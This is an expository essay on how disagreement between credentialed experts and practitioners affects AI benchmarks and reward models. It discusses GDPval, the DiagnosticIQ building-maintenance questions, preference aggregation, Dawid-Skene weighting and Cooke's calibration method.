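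People who do the same job evidently don't always share the same idea of good work. The graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues count it as half an agreement if one grader prefers the model's work and another calls it a tie. Two people choosing a winner at random would agree about half the time, so the agreement beyond chance is roughly 0.4, close to the figure for HealthBench's physicians. When the researchers showed new graders some of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the new ratings favoured GPT-5.

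Patwardhan and colleagues also looked for recruits with a history of recognition, promotion and management responsibility, and they report in a later version of the paper that they accepted about 10% of applicants. For counter clerks, these criteria may favour people who have since been promoted away from the counter. As the Australian and New Zealand workshops showed, the people whom colleagues respect most aren't reliably the most accurate.

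Graders judged a finished file, so presentation mattered a lot. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work, especially the formatting, raised its win rate by about five percentage points. One industrial engineer praised the workplace redesign tasks for including practical concerns such as walking distances. Graders could judge whether the drawing looked sensible, but nobody built the new layout to measure walking times.

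### Which jobs are missing?

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each, they chose up to five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. Total pay depends on both the number of workers and what each earns, so the list includes recreation workers and rental clerks as well as lawyers. The researchers had GPT-4o classify every task in a government database of occupations as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, with each task weighted by its frequency, importance and relevance. OpenAI calls this threshold a starting point for the first version.

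These two steps exclude most manual trades. Construction and agriculture aren't among the nine sectors, so builders and farmers were excluded regardless of how digital their work was. In the remaining sectors, the 60% rule removed most people who work with their hands. The manufacturing list includes mechanical engineers and the supervisors of production workers, but not mechanics or the production workers themselves.

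The rule also accepts or rejects an occupation as a whole. If 45% of an electrician's work were quotes, load calculations and reading plans, GDPval would include none of it, although a model could attempt all of it. Registered nurses qualified, but only with tasks they can do on a computer. GDPval excludes physical work, communication between people, and tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge. A nurse could therefore grade a written discharge plan, but not how someone explained it to the patient's daughter.

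Patwardhan and colleagues say they plan to add more industries to GDPval. Others have built on it in ways that give practitioners a smaller role. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes how the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis tests new models on the 220 public tasks and grades the results automatically, because paid human graders are slow and expensive. As a result, people in the job no longer decide which answer is better. OpenAI's own automatic grader agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, nearly as often as human graders agreed with each other, but it did worse on the company's more capable models.

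Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reject GDPval's approach to choosing work. They expect AI revenue to be concentrated in a few fields at first, so they think it is a mistake to build a benchmark around shares of GDP or a list of occupations. Their 11 fields include chip design, finance and law, but no manual trade.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives an idea of how unevenly benchmarks cover occupations. Mercor, which sells expert labelling, matched 29 benchmarks to the 923 occupations in the government database and found that 208 had a task with at least five benchmark prompts. Of those 208, 193 are in twelve of the 22 job families, all mostly office, professional or sales work. The other ten families, which include construction, repair, factory production, transport and farming, contain 382 occupations, of which 15 had such a task. Mercor set out to count public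 benchmarks in which models act as agents and still have room to improve, so the map may omit simpler tests of trade knowledge.

### From a building alarm to an exam question

One such test, *DiagnosticIQ*, covers the maintenance of heating, cooling and other building equipment. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) made its 6,690 multiple-choice questions from 118 alarm rules. They say that other benchmarks on aircraft maintenance, wind turbines and sensor failures test whether a model can recognise a fault, while theirs tests whether it can choose what to do about one.

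In a large building, sensors report temperatures, pressures and valve positions, and software raises an alarm when the readings match a rule. For example, an alarm might go off when an air handler, which conditions air and moves it around the building, has its cooling valve almost fully open but still supplies air that is too warm. A technician then has to work out why.

Ten people developed the rules over seven years. A reliability engineer wrote them, a system administrator coded them, and a committee of two to eight people met every two weeks to refine the logic, using guidelines from ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers. The team members had 10 to 15 years' experience maintaining and managing equipment and held professional certificates. Like HealthBench's physicians, they were both practitioners and credentialed experts.

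Each rule comes with a list of possible causes or actions. To make a question, a program takes one item from the list as the right answer and adds wrong answers from other rules' lists, leaving out anything also on this rule's list. Repeating this for different items and combinations of readings produces about 45 questions per rule. Models tend to do either well or badly on all the questions from one rule, so De Silva and colleagues calculate that the 5,180 questions of this type contain about as much information as 130 independent ones.

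The answer key records whether a cause is on the list for a particular rule. The paper describes the listed actions as hypotheses for a technician to verify, which is a sensible way to use them in a building. But when the list is used as an exam key, a cause that its writers left out counts as wrong even if it could produce exactly those readings.

### A pump that won't change speed

One question concerns a pump whose motor has a variable-speed drive. The drive should speed the pump up or slow it down until the pressure difference across it reaches a target. For two hours, the pressure has been more than 4 psi away from the target, yet the drive's output has stayed at its daily average, somewhere above 35%. The question offers four explanations:

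- someone has overwritten a lighting schedule
- the equipment is the wrong size
- the unit is blowing off too much air
- the static pressure sensors need calibration, repair or replacement

The answer key gives faulty sensors as the cause. That is possible, since false readings could make a healthy pump look wrong. But De Silva and colleagues also asked experts to rate a model's explanations of the answers, and one expert gave the explanation for this question 2 out of 10. The expert wrote that the rule is meant to find a drive that should be changing speed but isn't, and suggested three possible causes that aren't among the options: the drive is in manual mode, the controls are in manual mode, or the control system has failed.

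The expert criticised the explanation but didn't say the answer key was wrong. Still, a mechanic who thought first of manual mode would have to choose a second-best answer. "The wrong size" is also hard to rule out, because a pump that is too small could run at full speed all day and still miss its target. A mechanic who chose it for that reason would be marked wrong.

Another question describes a chiller that is switched off but has drawn more than 5 kilowatts for three hours. The key's answer is "could be oil heater", and one of the wrong options is "excess equipment is on", even though a running oil heater is also equipment that is on. The expert who reviewed this explanation gave it 10 out of 10 and liked that it hinted the other option could also be right.

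### Nine people take the test

De Silva and colleagues tested how hard the questions are by giving 40 of them to nine practitioners from their research network. Six reported some relevant experience and three only basic familiarity. Most worked in operations or monitoring, where they watch sensor data, respond to alarms and pass on faults they can't diagnose. None held fault-detection certificates like those of the people who wrote the rules. They answered on a web form without looking anything up, so, like the radiologists who saw only one mammogram, they couldn't do much of what they would do at work.

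They averaged 45.0%, with scores from 25.0% to 67.5%. Guessing would give 25%. The researchers then singled out four people as having direct experience of air handlers and chillers. The published figures also make it possible to work out how the other five did:

| | Air-handler questions | Chiller questions | All 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with claimed experience | 43.8% | 41.7% | 41.9% |
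| Other five | 42.0% | 40.0% | 47.5% |

De Silva and colleagues conclude that working with the equipment did not help people recognise its faults, and that the benchmark requires specialist knowledge. But the grouping is doubtful, because only one of the four people counted as having worked with the equipment listed air handlers by name. That person scored 55.0% over all 40 questions. Another, who listed heating and cooling equipment in general, scored 47.5%, and the two who listed chillers or refrigeration equipment scored 40.0% and 25.0%. These scores would fit the idea that the right experience helps, but the highest scorer claimed only basic familiarity, and nine people are too few to settle the question.

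The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73.6%, nearly 29 points above the practitioners' average, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the model's covers the full benchmark and gives each type of equipment equal weight. On the 40 questions that the practitioners answered, the 29 models averaged 56.0%, 11 points above the practitioners. The best model on those questions scored 80.0%, and seven models beat the best practitioner.

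### Were the practitioners wrong, or was the key too narrow?

If the key is sound, the low scores mean the practitioners couldn't diagnose these faults. But they may have named causes that a good technician would check and that the rule doesn't list.

On 12 of the 40 questions, none of the nine practitioners chose the key's answer. Ignorance alone is unlikely to explain this. If all nine had guessed among four options on every question, the chance of all of them missing a given question would be 0.75⁹, or about 7.5%, so we would expect about three such questions. Something seems to have led them away from the key on the others. On average, two practitioners gave the same answer 55% of the time, which is more often than they agreed with the key.

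The practitioners could have shared a misconception, as people with similar jobs sometimes do, or a reasonable answer that wasn't on the list. The wording of some keyed answers makes the second possibility more plausible. De Silva and colleagues report that the answers among the 12 that most models also missed included "Larger AHU problem" (AHU means air handling unit) and "Heating issues with the AHU". A technician looking for a cause might well pass over both as too vague. The researchers also scored the practitioners by matching the text of their answers to the key, so matching errors could have contributed.

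Some evidence supports the answer key. The people who wrote the rules rated all 12 questions as entry-level, and on four of them at least 25 of the 29 models chose the keyed answer. Since the models didn't write the rules, this suggests that those four answers follow from widely available knowledge. The leading models' scores fell only about two percentage points when the researchers masked words that the question shared with exactly one option, so these models weren't simply matching words.

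However, models may choose the fault that usually goes with the equipment without checking whether the readings fit. De Silva and colleagues tested this by reversing the inequalities in the questions and adding "None of the above", which became the correct answer. In the pump question, for example, the pressure was now within 4 psi of its target, so there was no pressure fault to explain. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the original answer 63% of the time and the correct one only 21%. The models' agreement with the key is therefore weaker evidence that the key gives the best diagnosis.

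The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because it compared everyone's answers with the same lists. A better test would give the 40 questions to certified specialists who had never seen the rules. If they scored 90%, the practitioners probably lacked specialist knowledge, but if they scored 50%, the problem would more likely be the answer key. De Silva and colleagues leave a study with such specialists to future work.

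The rules have some connection to real results because their owners monitored savings for six months and used what they learned to refine them, which is more than most writers of medical rubrics can do. But a lower energy bill shows only that responding to an alarm was worthwhile, not whether the technician found a bad sensor or a drive that someone had left in manual mode.

### Codes people must follow and advice they can test

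DiagnosticIQ's rules are advice, so it is legal to check the drive before the sensors. Other written rules in the trades are legally binding, such as the National Electrical Code in U.S. states and cities that have adopted it. When a written rule and site practice differ, a developer needs to know whether the rule is binding before choosing a label.

Suppose a code requires a metre of clear space in front of an electrical panel, but an electrician has fitted panels in tighter cupboards for 30 years and never heard of an accident. If a customer asks a chatbot whether a panel is allowed in one of those cupboards, the ground-truth answer should come from the code, as interpreted by whoever enforces it. The electrician's record doesn't change that answer, even if every other electrician in town fits panels the same way.

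If a customer asks whether a panel in a cupboard is safe, the electrician's experience counts for little. If one such panel in 10,000 led to a serious accident, an electrician who fitted 100 a year for 30 years would have a 74% chance of never seeing an accident. The people who write the electrical code may have accident reports from the whole country, which would make them better judges of the risk. Experience counts for more when a fault shows up within days. If a fan belt slips when fitted the way the manual recommends, a mechanic who fits belts every week will soon learn that the manual is wrong.

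The Cumbrian sheep farmers dealt with both kinds of rule after Chernobyl. The ban on moving sheep was law, while the suggestion that they keep lambs on the valley grass was advice about what would work. A single label such as "follows official guidance" would combine the two. A developer could avoid this by asking raters separately whether an answer is legal and whether it would work.

### What it costs to watch a repair

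A GDPval grader needs a computer and about an hour. To find out whether a mechanic or the answer key is right about a pump, someone has to visit it, try one remedy and wait to see whether the alarm returns. The result settles only that case. Suppose one source's advice fixes 70% of faults and another's fixes 80%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 300 repairs for each source to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to give some customers the worse advice.

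In farming, it takes even longer to learn whether advice was good, because many crops give one harvest a year and the weather can affect it more than the advice does. Developers who treat farmers only as data collectors, as Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan found, can get thousands of photographs of diseased leaves without learning which treatment the farmers would have chosen or whether it would have saved the crop.

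Repair records are an easier way to learn outcomes, since technicians often note what they replaced and the monitoring software shows whether the alarm came back. But a technician who wants to avoid a second visit may recalibrate the sensor, reset the drive and change a valve on the same afternoon. The record would then show that the pump was fixed, but not which of the three had been faulty.

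## What does a reward model learn when its labellers disagree?

The training data for a reward model normally show which answer each rater chose, but not whether the rater was a nurse or a professor. If the two groups tend to choose differently, the model's scores depend on how many of each the developer hired.

### How hiring sets the score

In the Bradley–Terry preference formula, the probability that a rater picks answer A is σ(g), where g is A's reward minus B's. Suppose that a share p of the labels for a pair of answers favours A. The average penalty per label is then

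L(g) = −p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(g)).

The slope of L is σ(g) − p, so the penalty is smallest when σ(g) = p. Solving for g gives

g = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Take the two answers about the old man going home with heart failure, and suppose that 90% of credentialed experts but only 10% of practitioners prefer the long answer A. The result depends on the mix of raters:

| Credentialed experts : practitioners | Share of labels for A | Reward gap, A minus B |
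|---|---|---|
| 80 : 20 | 0.74 | +1.05 |
| 50 : 50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20 : 80 | 0.26 | −1.05 |

Only the mix of labellers changes between the rows, not their opinions. A developer who recruits mostly through a website for doctors gets a reward model that favours A, and one who recruits mostly through a nursing agency gets the opposite. The finished model contains no record that there were two groups. A gap of +1.05 could equally come from a single group whose members all lean slightly towards A and pick it 74% of the time.

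Taking a majority vote before training widens the gap. If the developer asks three raters from the 80:20 pool about each such pair and keeps only the majority's choice, A wins 83% of the time and the gap grows to 1.60.

Training the chatbot can exaggerate the preference further. Developers usually reward the chatbot for high scores and penalise it for drifting from its starting point. The best trade-off multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(g/β), where g is the gap between their scores and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the chatbot initially gives A and B equally often. With a gap of 1.05 and β = 1, it would learn to give A 74% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.2, it would give A more than 99% of the time, although about a quarter of the labels favoured B.

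A few people can have this much influence in specialised fields. Jafari and colleagues, whose three psychiatrists scored the same answers by conflicting standards, point out that about 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to fine-tune a model for a specialised task. One or two experts could label all of them.

### A third answer can change the winner

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call a rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that, with enough data on randomly chosen pairs, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

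Under this rule, adding a worse copy of one answer can change which answer gets the highest reward. Suppose 60% of the raters are professors who rank the answers A, B, C, and 40% are nurses who rank them B, C, A. Answer C is a copy of B without the ward's phone number, so everyone ranks it below B. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its count is 0.60. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its count is 0.70. B therefore gets the highest reward, even though most raters prefer A to B and A would have won without C in the data.

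The professors could put A back on top by dishonestly marking C as better than B, which would lower B's count to 0.40. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

Comparisons also don't show how much a choice matters to someone. In an invented example from the same paper, a chatbot advises high school students on applying to college. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always identify which answer does the most good on average.

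### Can a developer infer who is accurate?

A developer might want to give more weight to accurate raters instead of counting every label equally. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Dawid and Skene, who had patient records in mind, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing any of the correct answers.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, explain the model behind it. Each item has an unknown true category, and each rater has some probability of giving each label when a particular category is true. The probability that category k is the truth for an item is proportional to

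π_k × θ_1k × θ_2k × … × θ_Jk.

Here π_k is how common category k is, and θ_jk is the chance that rater j would give the label they gave if k were the correct category.

Dawid and Skene's procedure, which they called "slow but sure", starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their labels with that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

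Dawid and Skene's method works well when raters make independent errors. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated raters who missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms, including a few who did worse than chance. With three labels per item, the method recovered 88.1% of the true answers, and a majority vote recovered 79.4%. Without the worse-than-chance raters, its lead was only 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points. The simulation favoured the method, though, because every simulated rater's errors were independent.

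### Four raters who share a mistake

Suppose four cardiologists and a ward nurse each judge whether 100 pieces of discharge advice are safe, and half of the pieces are. The nurse is right about all 100. The cardiologists all learned the same outdated rule, so they all misjudge the same 20 items, calling ten safe items unsafe and ten unsafe items safe. Each cardiologist's true accuracy is therefore 80%.

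On the 20 disputed items, the cardiologists outvote the nurse four to one, so the computer's first guess is wrong on all of them. Measured against that guess, each cardiologist is right on all 100 items and the nurse on 80. The next round therefore gives the cardiologists more weight, and the guess doesn't change. The method settles on an accuracy of nearly 100% for each cardiologist and about 80% for the nurse, the reverse of the truth.

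The wrong solution fits the model far better than the right one, so the starting guess isn't the main problem. If the four cardiologists each erred independently on 20% of items, all four would be wrong together on 0.2⁴ of them, or about one in 625. Here they were all wrong together on one in five. Under the model, these labels are about 10⁶⁵ times more probable if one nurse was wrong 20 times than if four cardiologists were wrong together 20 times. More items with the same pattern would only raise the probability the method assigns to the wrong solution.

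The formula wrongly assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true answer. It multiplies the raters' probabilities, so it counts one lesson that four people learned as four separate pieces of evidence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies the same problem in AI judges, which often share training data and prompts. It shows that the assumption can lead to the wrong answer with near-certainty even when the developer knows exactly how accurate each judge is.

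Suppose we change the hospital example so that the nurse is right 95% of the time and each cardiologist 80%, and the developer knows this. All four cardiologists call an item safe and the nurse calls it unsafe. If they err independently, the cardiologists' labels contribute odds of (0.8/0.2)⁴ = 256 to 1 that the item is safe, and the nurse's label contributes odds of 0.95/0.05 = 19 to 1 that it isn't. Together, the labels favour "safe" by about 13 to 1. But if the four cardiologists always give the same label, they should count as one rater, with odds of 4 to 1, and the labels then favour "unsafe" by 19 to 4.

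Balasubramanian and colleagues add terms to the model that represent how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree. They report that this outperformed the older methods when six language models judged relevance, toxicity and summaries. They also prove that a method that assumes judges are independent can keep making a fixed share of errors however many judges are added.

Even their approach couldn't settle the hospital case from the labels alone, because the cardiologists would always agree whether they were all right or had all learned the same mistake. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies a related limit. Swapping "safe" and "unsafe" in the true answers, and adjusting the raters' error rates to match, would produce exactly the same pattern of labels. To tell the two versions apart, a developer has to assume something the labels can't show, such as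 that a particular rater does better than chance.

Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that each item has one true answer. When *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to two sets of safety ratings, the model treated legitimate minority opinions as incompetence and put most of its probability on "unsafe". Munir and colleagues call this the "noisy sensor" fallacy.

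Weighting by reliability carries the same risk in preference training. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated a reliability for each of the 227 people who labelled MultiPref, a public set of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Most got a high weight, but a sizeable minority got a low one. Chatbots trained with these weights did better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another AI model picks the better answer. Some of the people with low weights were probably careless, but others may have been like the nurse, and the weights don't distinguish between them. The benchmark doesn't either, since its AI judge may favour the same answers as the majority.

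### Keeping the groups apart

The simplest remedy is to record who gave each label and predict each group's labels separately. In the discharge example, the credentialed experts' reward gap would then be ln(0.9/0.1) = +2.20 and the practitioners' −2.20, however many of each the developer hired. Hiring more nurses would only make the estimate of nurses' preferences more precise. The developer would then have to decide explicitly how to combine the two groups' preferences.

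Developers have to keep a record of which rater gave each label from the start. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) explain that without the raters' identities, infinitely many mixtures of opinion fit the same totals. Suppose raters split evenly on two pairs of answers. The same half may have chosen the longer answer both times, or each rater may have chosen the longer answer once and the shorter answer once.

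A labeller's job title may still be too coarse to predict their ratings. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) predicted how individual people would rate the toxicity of online comments on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard model, which made one prediction for everyone, was off by 0.90 points on average. Adding each person's groups, such as their race and politics, reduced the error to 0.81, and also adding an identifier for each person reduced it to 0.61. Occupation might matter more for medical advice than demographics do for toxicity, but the three psychiatrists shared an occupation and still disagreed.

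Gordon and colleagues used these predictions to let a developer choose a simulated jury. Their dataset had 107,620 comments, each labelled by five people from a pool of 17,280. The developer assigns each of 12 seats to a type of person, such as a Black woman or a conservative. The software repeatedly fills the seats with matching people from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages each jury's ratings. The verdict is the median of those averages. The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

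For the discharge question, a jury of four cardiologists and eight nurses would give A an average of 4.4 votes out of 12, so B would win. The jury's makeup affects the result in the same way as the hiring mix in the earlier table, but the developer can see it and change it without collecting new data. However, the jury can't include groups missing from the dataset, so a developer who never hired nurses can't add them later.

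Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries. In the 16 juries they analysed, the share of non-White members was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications, but because the comparison was with a standard classifier, some of the change may have come from better predictions of individuals rather than from the choice of jurors.

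### Can a reward model represent disagreement?

When nobody recorded who gave which label, a developer can at least detect that raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each answer a range of scores, with a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that everyone finds acceptable and an answer that half the raters love and half hate can have the same mean, but the second will have a much larger s.

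They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They also trained ordinary reward models on each half and on both together, and checked how often each preferred a harmful answer to a "jailbreak", a prompt written to trick a chatbot into giving one:

| Labels used | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer on harmless prompts | Variation explained |
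|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The last column, from the models with a range of scores, measures how much of the variation in reward depends on the answer rather than on hidden context. The drop to 0.53 revealed that the pooled labels mixed two standards, although the model was not given the standard behind each label.

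The researchers then scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. With one version of the model, this cut the rate of preferring harmful answers to 13.4%, with little loss of helpfulness. But when they used the mean score instead, the new models did worse than the ordinary one, at 30.5% and 32.1%. The improvement therefore came from scoring answers cautiously. In a hospital, the same rule would give a minority of raters something close to a veto.

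Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset. They trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined labels and measured the average gap between its scores for two answers. The gap was 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 where they agreed on a tie. Where raters strongly preferred opposite answers, it was 1.34, closer to the gap for an agreed winner than to the gap for a tie.

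Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every individual label, but the models still failed to distinguish disagreement from agreement. The formula gives a gap of zero when raters split evenly, but only for pairs whose split the model has learned. The model scores a new pair based on similar ones, so if longer answers have usually won, it will give the longer one a higher score. Models that gave a range of scores were better at identifying the pairs that divided raters, improving the AUC by 0.16.

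Halpern and colleagues trained several reward models rather than one and weighted them so that the weighted share of models that score an answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. Each new model is trained on the errors left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, one of which used AI-generated scores in place of human labels, two to four reward models matched the raters' splits better than any single model could, even one that always scored the majority's choice higher.

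That comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage, since an ordinary reward model can also express a 74% preference through the size of the gap between its scores. But a chatbot trained on those scores may give A almost every time, while separate chatbots trained on separate reward models would keep both kinds of answer available.

*PrefMoE* (2026) also divides the work, in this case among specialised parts of a single reward model. As the number of people labelling a fixed set of comparisons grew from 10 to 100, its performance stayed steady while other reward models got worse. The tasks involved controlling simulated bodies, so the result may not carry over to medical advice.

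### The chatbot still has to answer

One objection is that keeping two reward models may only postpone the choice, because the chatbot still has to answer the old man's daughter.

Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use several models. A system can show the user different answers or merge them, pick the model that suits the user's stated preferences, or choose a model at random in proportion to its weight. Choosing at random could make sense for writing stories, but here it would give some families the nurse's answer and others the professor's for reasons unrelated to the patient. Merging the answers might add the ward's phone number to answer A but keep all the detail the nurse thinks the daughter will forget.

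Letting the user decide seems better suited to a disagreement about length. The daughter could get the short answer and ask for the full table of tablets if she wants it. Zhang and colleagues found that verbosity was the most common factor in disagreements between raters, present in 38% of those they classified in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. An unclear request was a factor in about a fifth, and a chatbot can often deal with that by asking a question. But they also found that AI judges tend to mark chatbots down for asking, even where human raters are divided, so a developer who follows a benchmark scored by AI judges may train its chatbot not to ask.

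A user's preferences can't settle a factual dispute. If the four cardiologists are wrong about whether a tablet is safe, the daughter needs the nurse's answer, whatever kind of advice she prefers. The developer therefore has to find out who is right.

The objection is therefore right that someone must choose, but this doesn't favour a pooled reward model, because a developer who pools labels also chooses an answer, one that depends on whom they happened to hire.

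### Has anyone compared the two reward models?

A limited search of research papers found no experiment that trained one reward model on practitioners' labels and another on credentialed experts' labels and compared the resulting systems. The closest is Siththaranjan and colleagues' comparison of helpfulness and harmlessness, which shows that separating labels can reveal very large differences. But those raters had different instructions, and the study did not separate them by expertise. Two professions working from the same instructions might differ much less.

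MultiPref could support a partial test, because each pair of answers has labels from two people with graduate degrees and two ordinary crowd workers. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on this dataset to study how strongly raters preferred an answer, not whether the two groups differed. The test would be only partial because most of the crowd workers would not be practitioners of the subjects they were judging.

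*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) describes reward models built for counselling, which did much better than general ones on the project's own test set. The labels were synthetic. Two professional psychotherapists checked 200 of them, and one agreed with 184 and the other with 170. The experiment shows that specialised data can change a reward model, but it didn't compare therapists with academics.

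*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analysed 5,146 comparisons that clinicians made between answers. Of the variation in preferences that the researchers could explain, 48.3% was associated with accuracy and harmlessness, and 51.7% (66.4% in urology) with length, clarity and completeness. This suggests that a reward model trained on these comparisons would learn clinicians' preferences about writing style as well as medicine.

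The paper calls length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, but the professor could reasonably object that leaving out a dangerous side effect is a matter of safety. The clinicians also had both credentials and experience, so the study can't show which part of their preferences came from training and which from practice.

A developer could run a useful version of the missing experiment fairly cheaply by having nurses and cardiologists label the same 2,000 pairs of answers, training a reward model on each group's labels, and comparing the two models on new pairs. A fair test would also need two models trained on different halves of the nurses' labels, to show how often reward models disagree by chance. If the nurses' model and the cardiologists' model disagreed no more often than those two, it would hardly matter for that task which group the developer hired.

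## How can a disagreement be settled without going by title?

If the nurses' reward model and the cardiologists' often chose different answers, the developer would know that the choice of labellers mattered, but not whose labels to use. Letting the professor decide because of her title, or hiring enough nurses to outvote her, wouldn't test who is right. Researchers have proposed several methods that don't depend on job titles, though most still tend to favour one group.

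### Wait for the outcome

An outcome label settles a dispute most convincingly when people can measure the result soon and both sides agree that it matters. Each side first writes down what it expects, and someone who doesn't know the predictions records what happens. The dispute about the whales was settled this way, with underwater microphones. Outcomes can also reveal things no expert was looking for. For example, a neural network trained on patients' own reports of knee pain detected something that radiologists' grades missed.

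Often, though, the records cover only the cases that someone chose to test. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A specialist and a nurse each name the 100 patients they most suspect, but only the specialist can order a biopsy:

| Who suspected the patient | Patients | Really ill | Biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Only the specialist | 50 | 20 | Yes |
| Only the nurse | 50 | 30 | No |
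| Neither | 850 | 10 | No |

The nurse was right about 70 of her patients and the specialist about 60. But if the developer counts everyone without a biopsy as healthy, the nurse gets credit for only 40. If the developer leaves those patients out, she seems to be right 80% of the time, because most of her mistakes were among them. More records of the same kind wouldn't help. Someone would have to biopsy a random sample of the patients the specialist didn't select, which is hard to justify if the test is risky.

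Treatment can similarly make a correct warning look like a false alarm, as when a nurse warns that a patient is getting worse and the doctors act in time for him to recover.

In the discharge case, the developer could give families answer A or answer B at random and count the tablets a week later. As with the pump repairs, the developer would need about 300 families per answer to detect a fall in mistakes from 30% to 20%. That trial is manageable, but it measures only the mistakes the nurse worries about. The professor's full list of symptoms might save one patient in 500, and a group of 300 would more likely than not include no such patient. Outcome labels therefore tend to favour people, often practitioners, whose advice has frequent, quick results over people who warn of rare or late harm.

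### Test the experts on other questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method in the late 1980s for disputes in which nobody can measure the answer in time. It weights experts by how well they do on calibration questions from their own field. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists uses in nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and the melting of ice sheets. One of its example questions asks how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

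For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below her low value, a 5% chance that it is above her high value, and an even chance that it is on either side of the middle. Over 20 questions, the truth should therefore fall below her range about once, in the lower part nine times, in the upper part nine times and above it once. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula that measures how far an expert departs from this pattern:

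T = 2N × Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k)

N is the number of questions, s_k is the share of true values that fell in part k, and p_k is the share that should have. The accuracy score C is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by luck, which comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are two invented experts:

| | Below range | Lower part | Upper part | Above range | T | C |
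|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cautious expert | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Overconfident expert | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 12.45 | 0.006 |

A second score, I, rewards precision. It averages Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k) over the questions, where r_k is the share of the whole plausible range that part k covers, so narrower ranges score higher. An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C falls below a cut-off. The analyst sets the cut-off where the pooled forecast scores best. If the overconfident expert scores 2 for precision and the cautious one scores 1, the products are 0.012 and 0.97, so the cautious expert gets 99% of the weight even without a cut-off.

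### Does Cooke's method work?

Cooke and colleagues analysed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the usual 5% level, which is a good reason not to rely on credentials. The researchers weighted the experts using their answers to 80% of each study's questions, then tested the weights on the rest. The weighted forecast scored higher than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. It was slightly less accurate on Cooke's measure (0.43 against 0.54) but considerably more precise.

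Luck doesn't explain the differences between experts. When Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, the shuffled experts usually differed from one another less than the real ones did.

Much of the benefit may come simply from asking experts for ranges. Combining their full ranges with equal weights made the typical error about 32% smaller than averaging their middle values did, and weighting the ranges by performance made it 39% smaller. On the beef question, the average of 48 experts' middle values was 533, while both ways of combining their ranges gave a middle value close to 200.

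The method did less well in a large World Health Organization study, in which 72 experts estimated how people catch diseases from food. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports that only four of them passed the accuracy test. Performance weights beat equal weights in 69% of the panels, compared with 97% of earlier studies, and both figures overstate the advantage because they come from the same questions that set the weights. The experts worked remotely and had never done anything like it. Those who gave narrower ranges tended to be less accurate, so a developer who gave the most confident raters more weight would have made the results worse.

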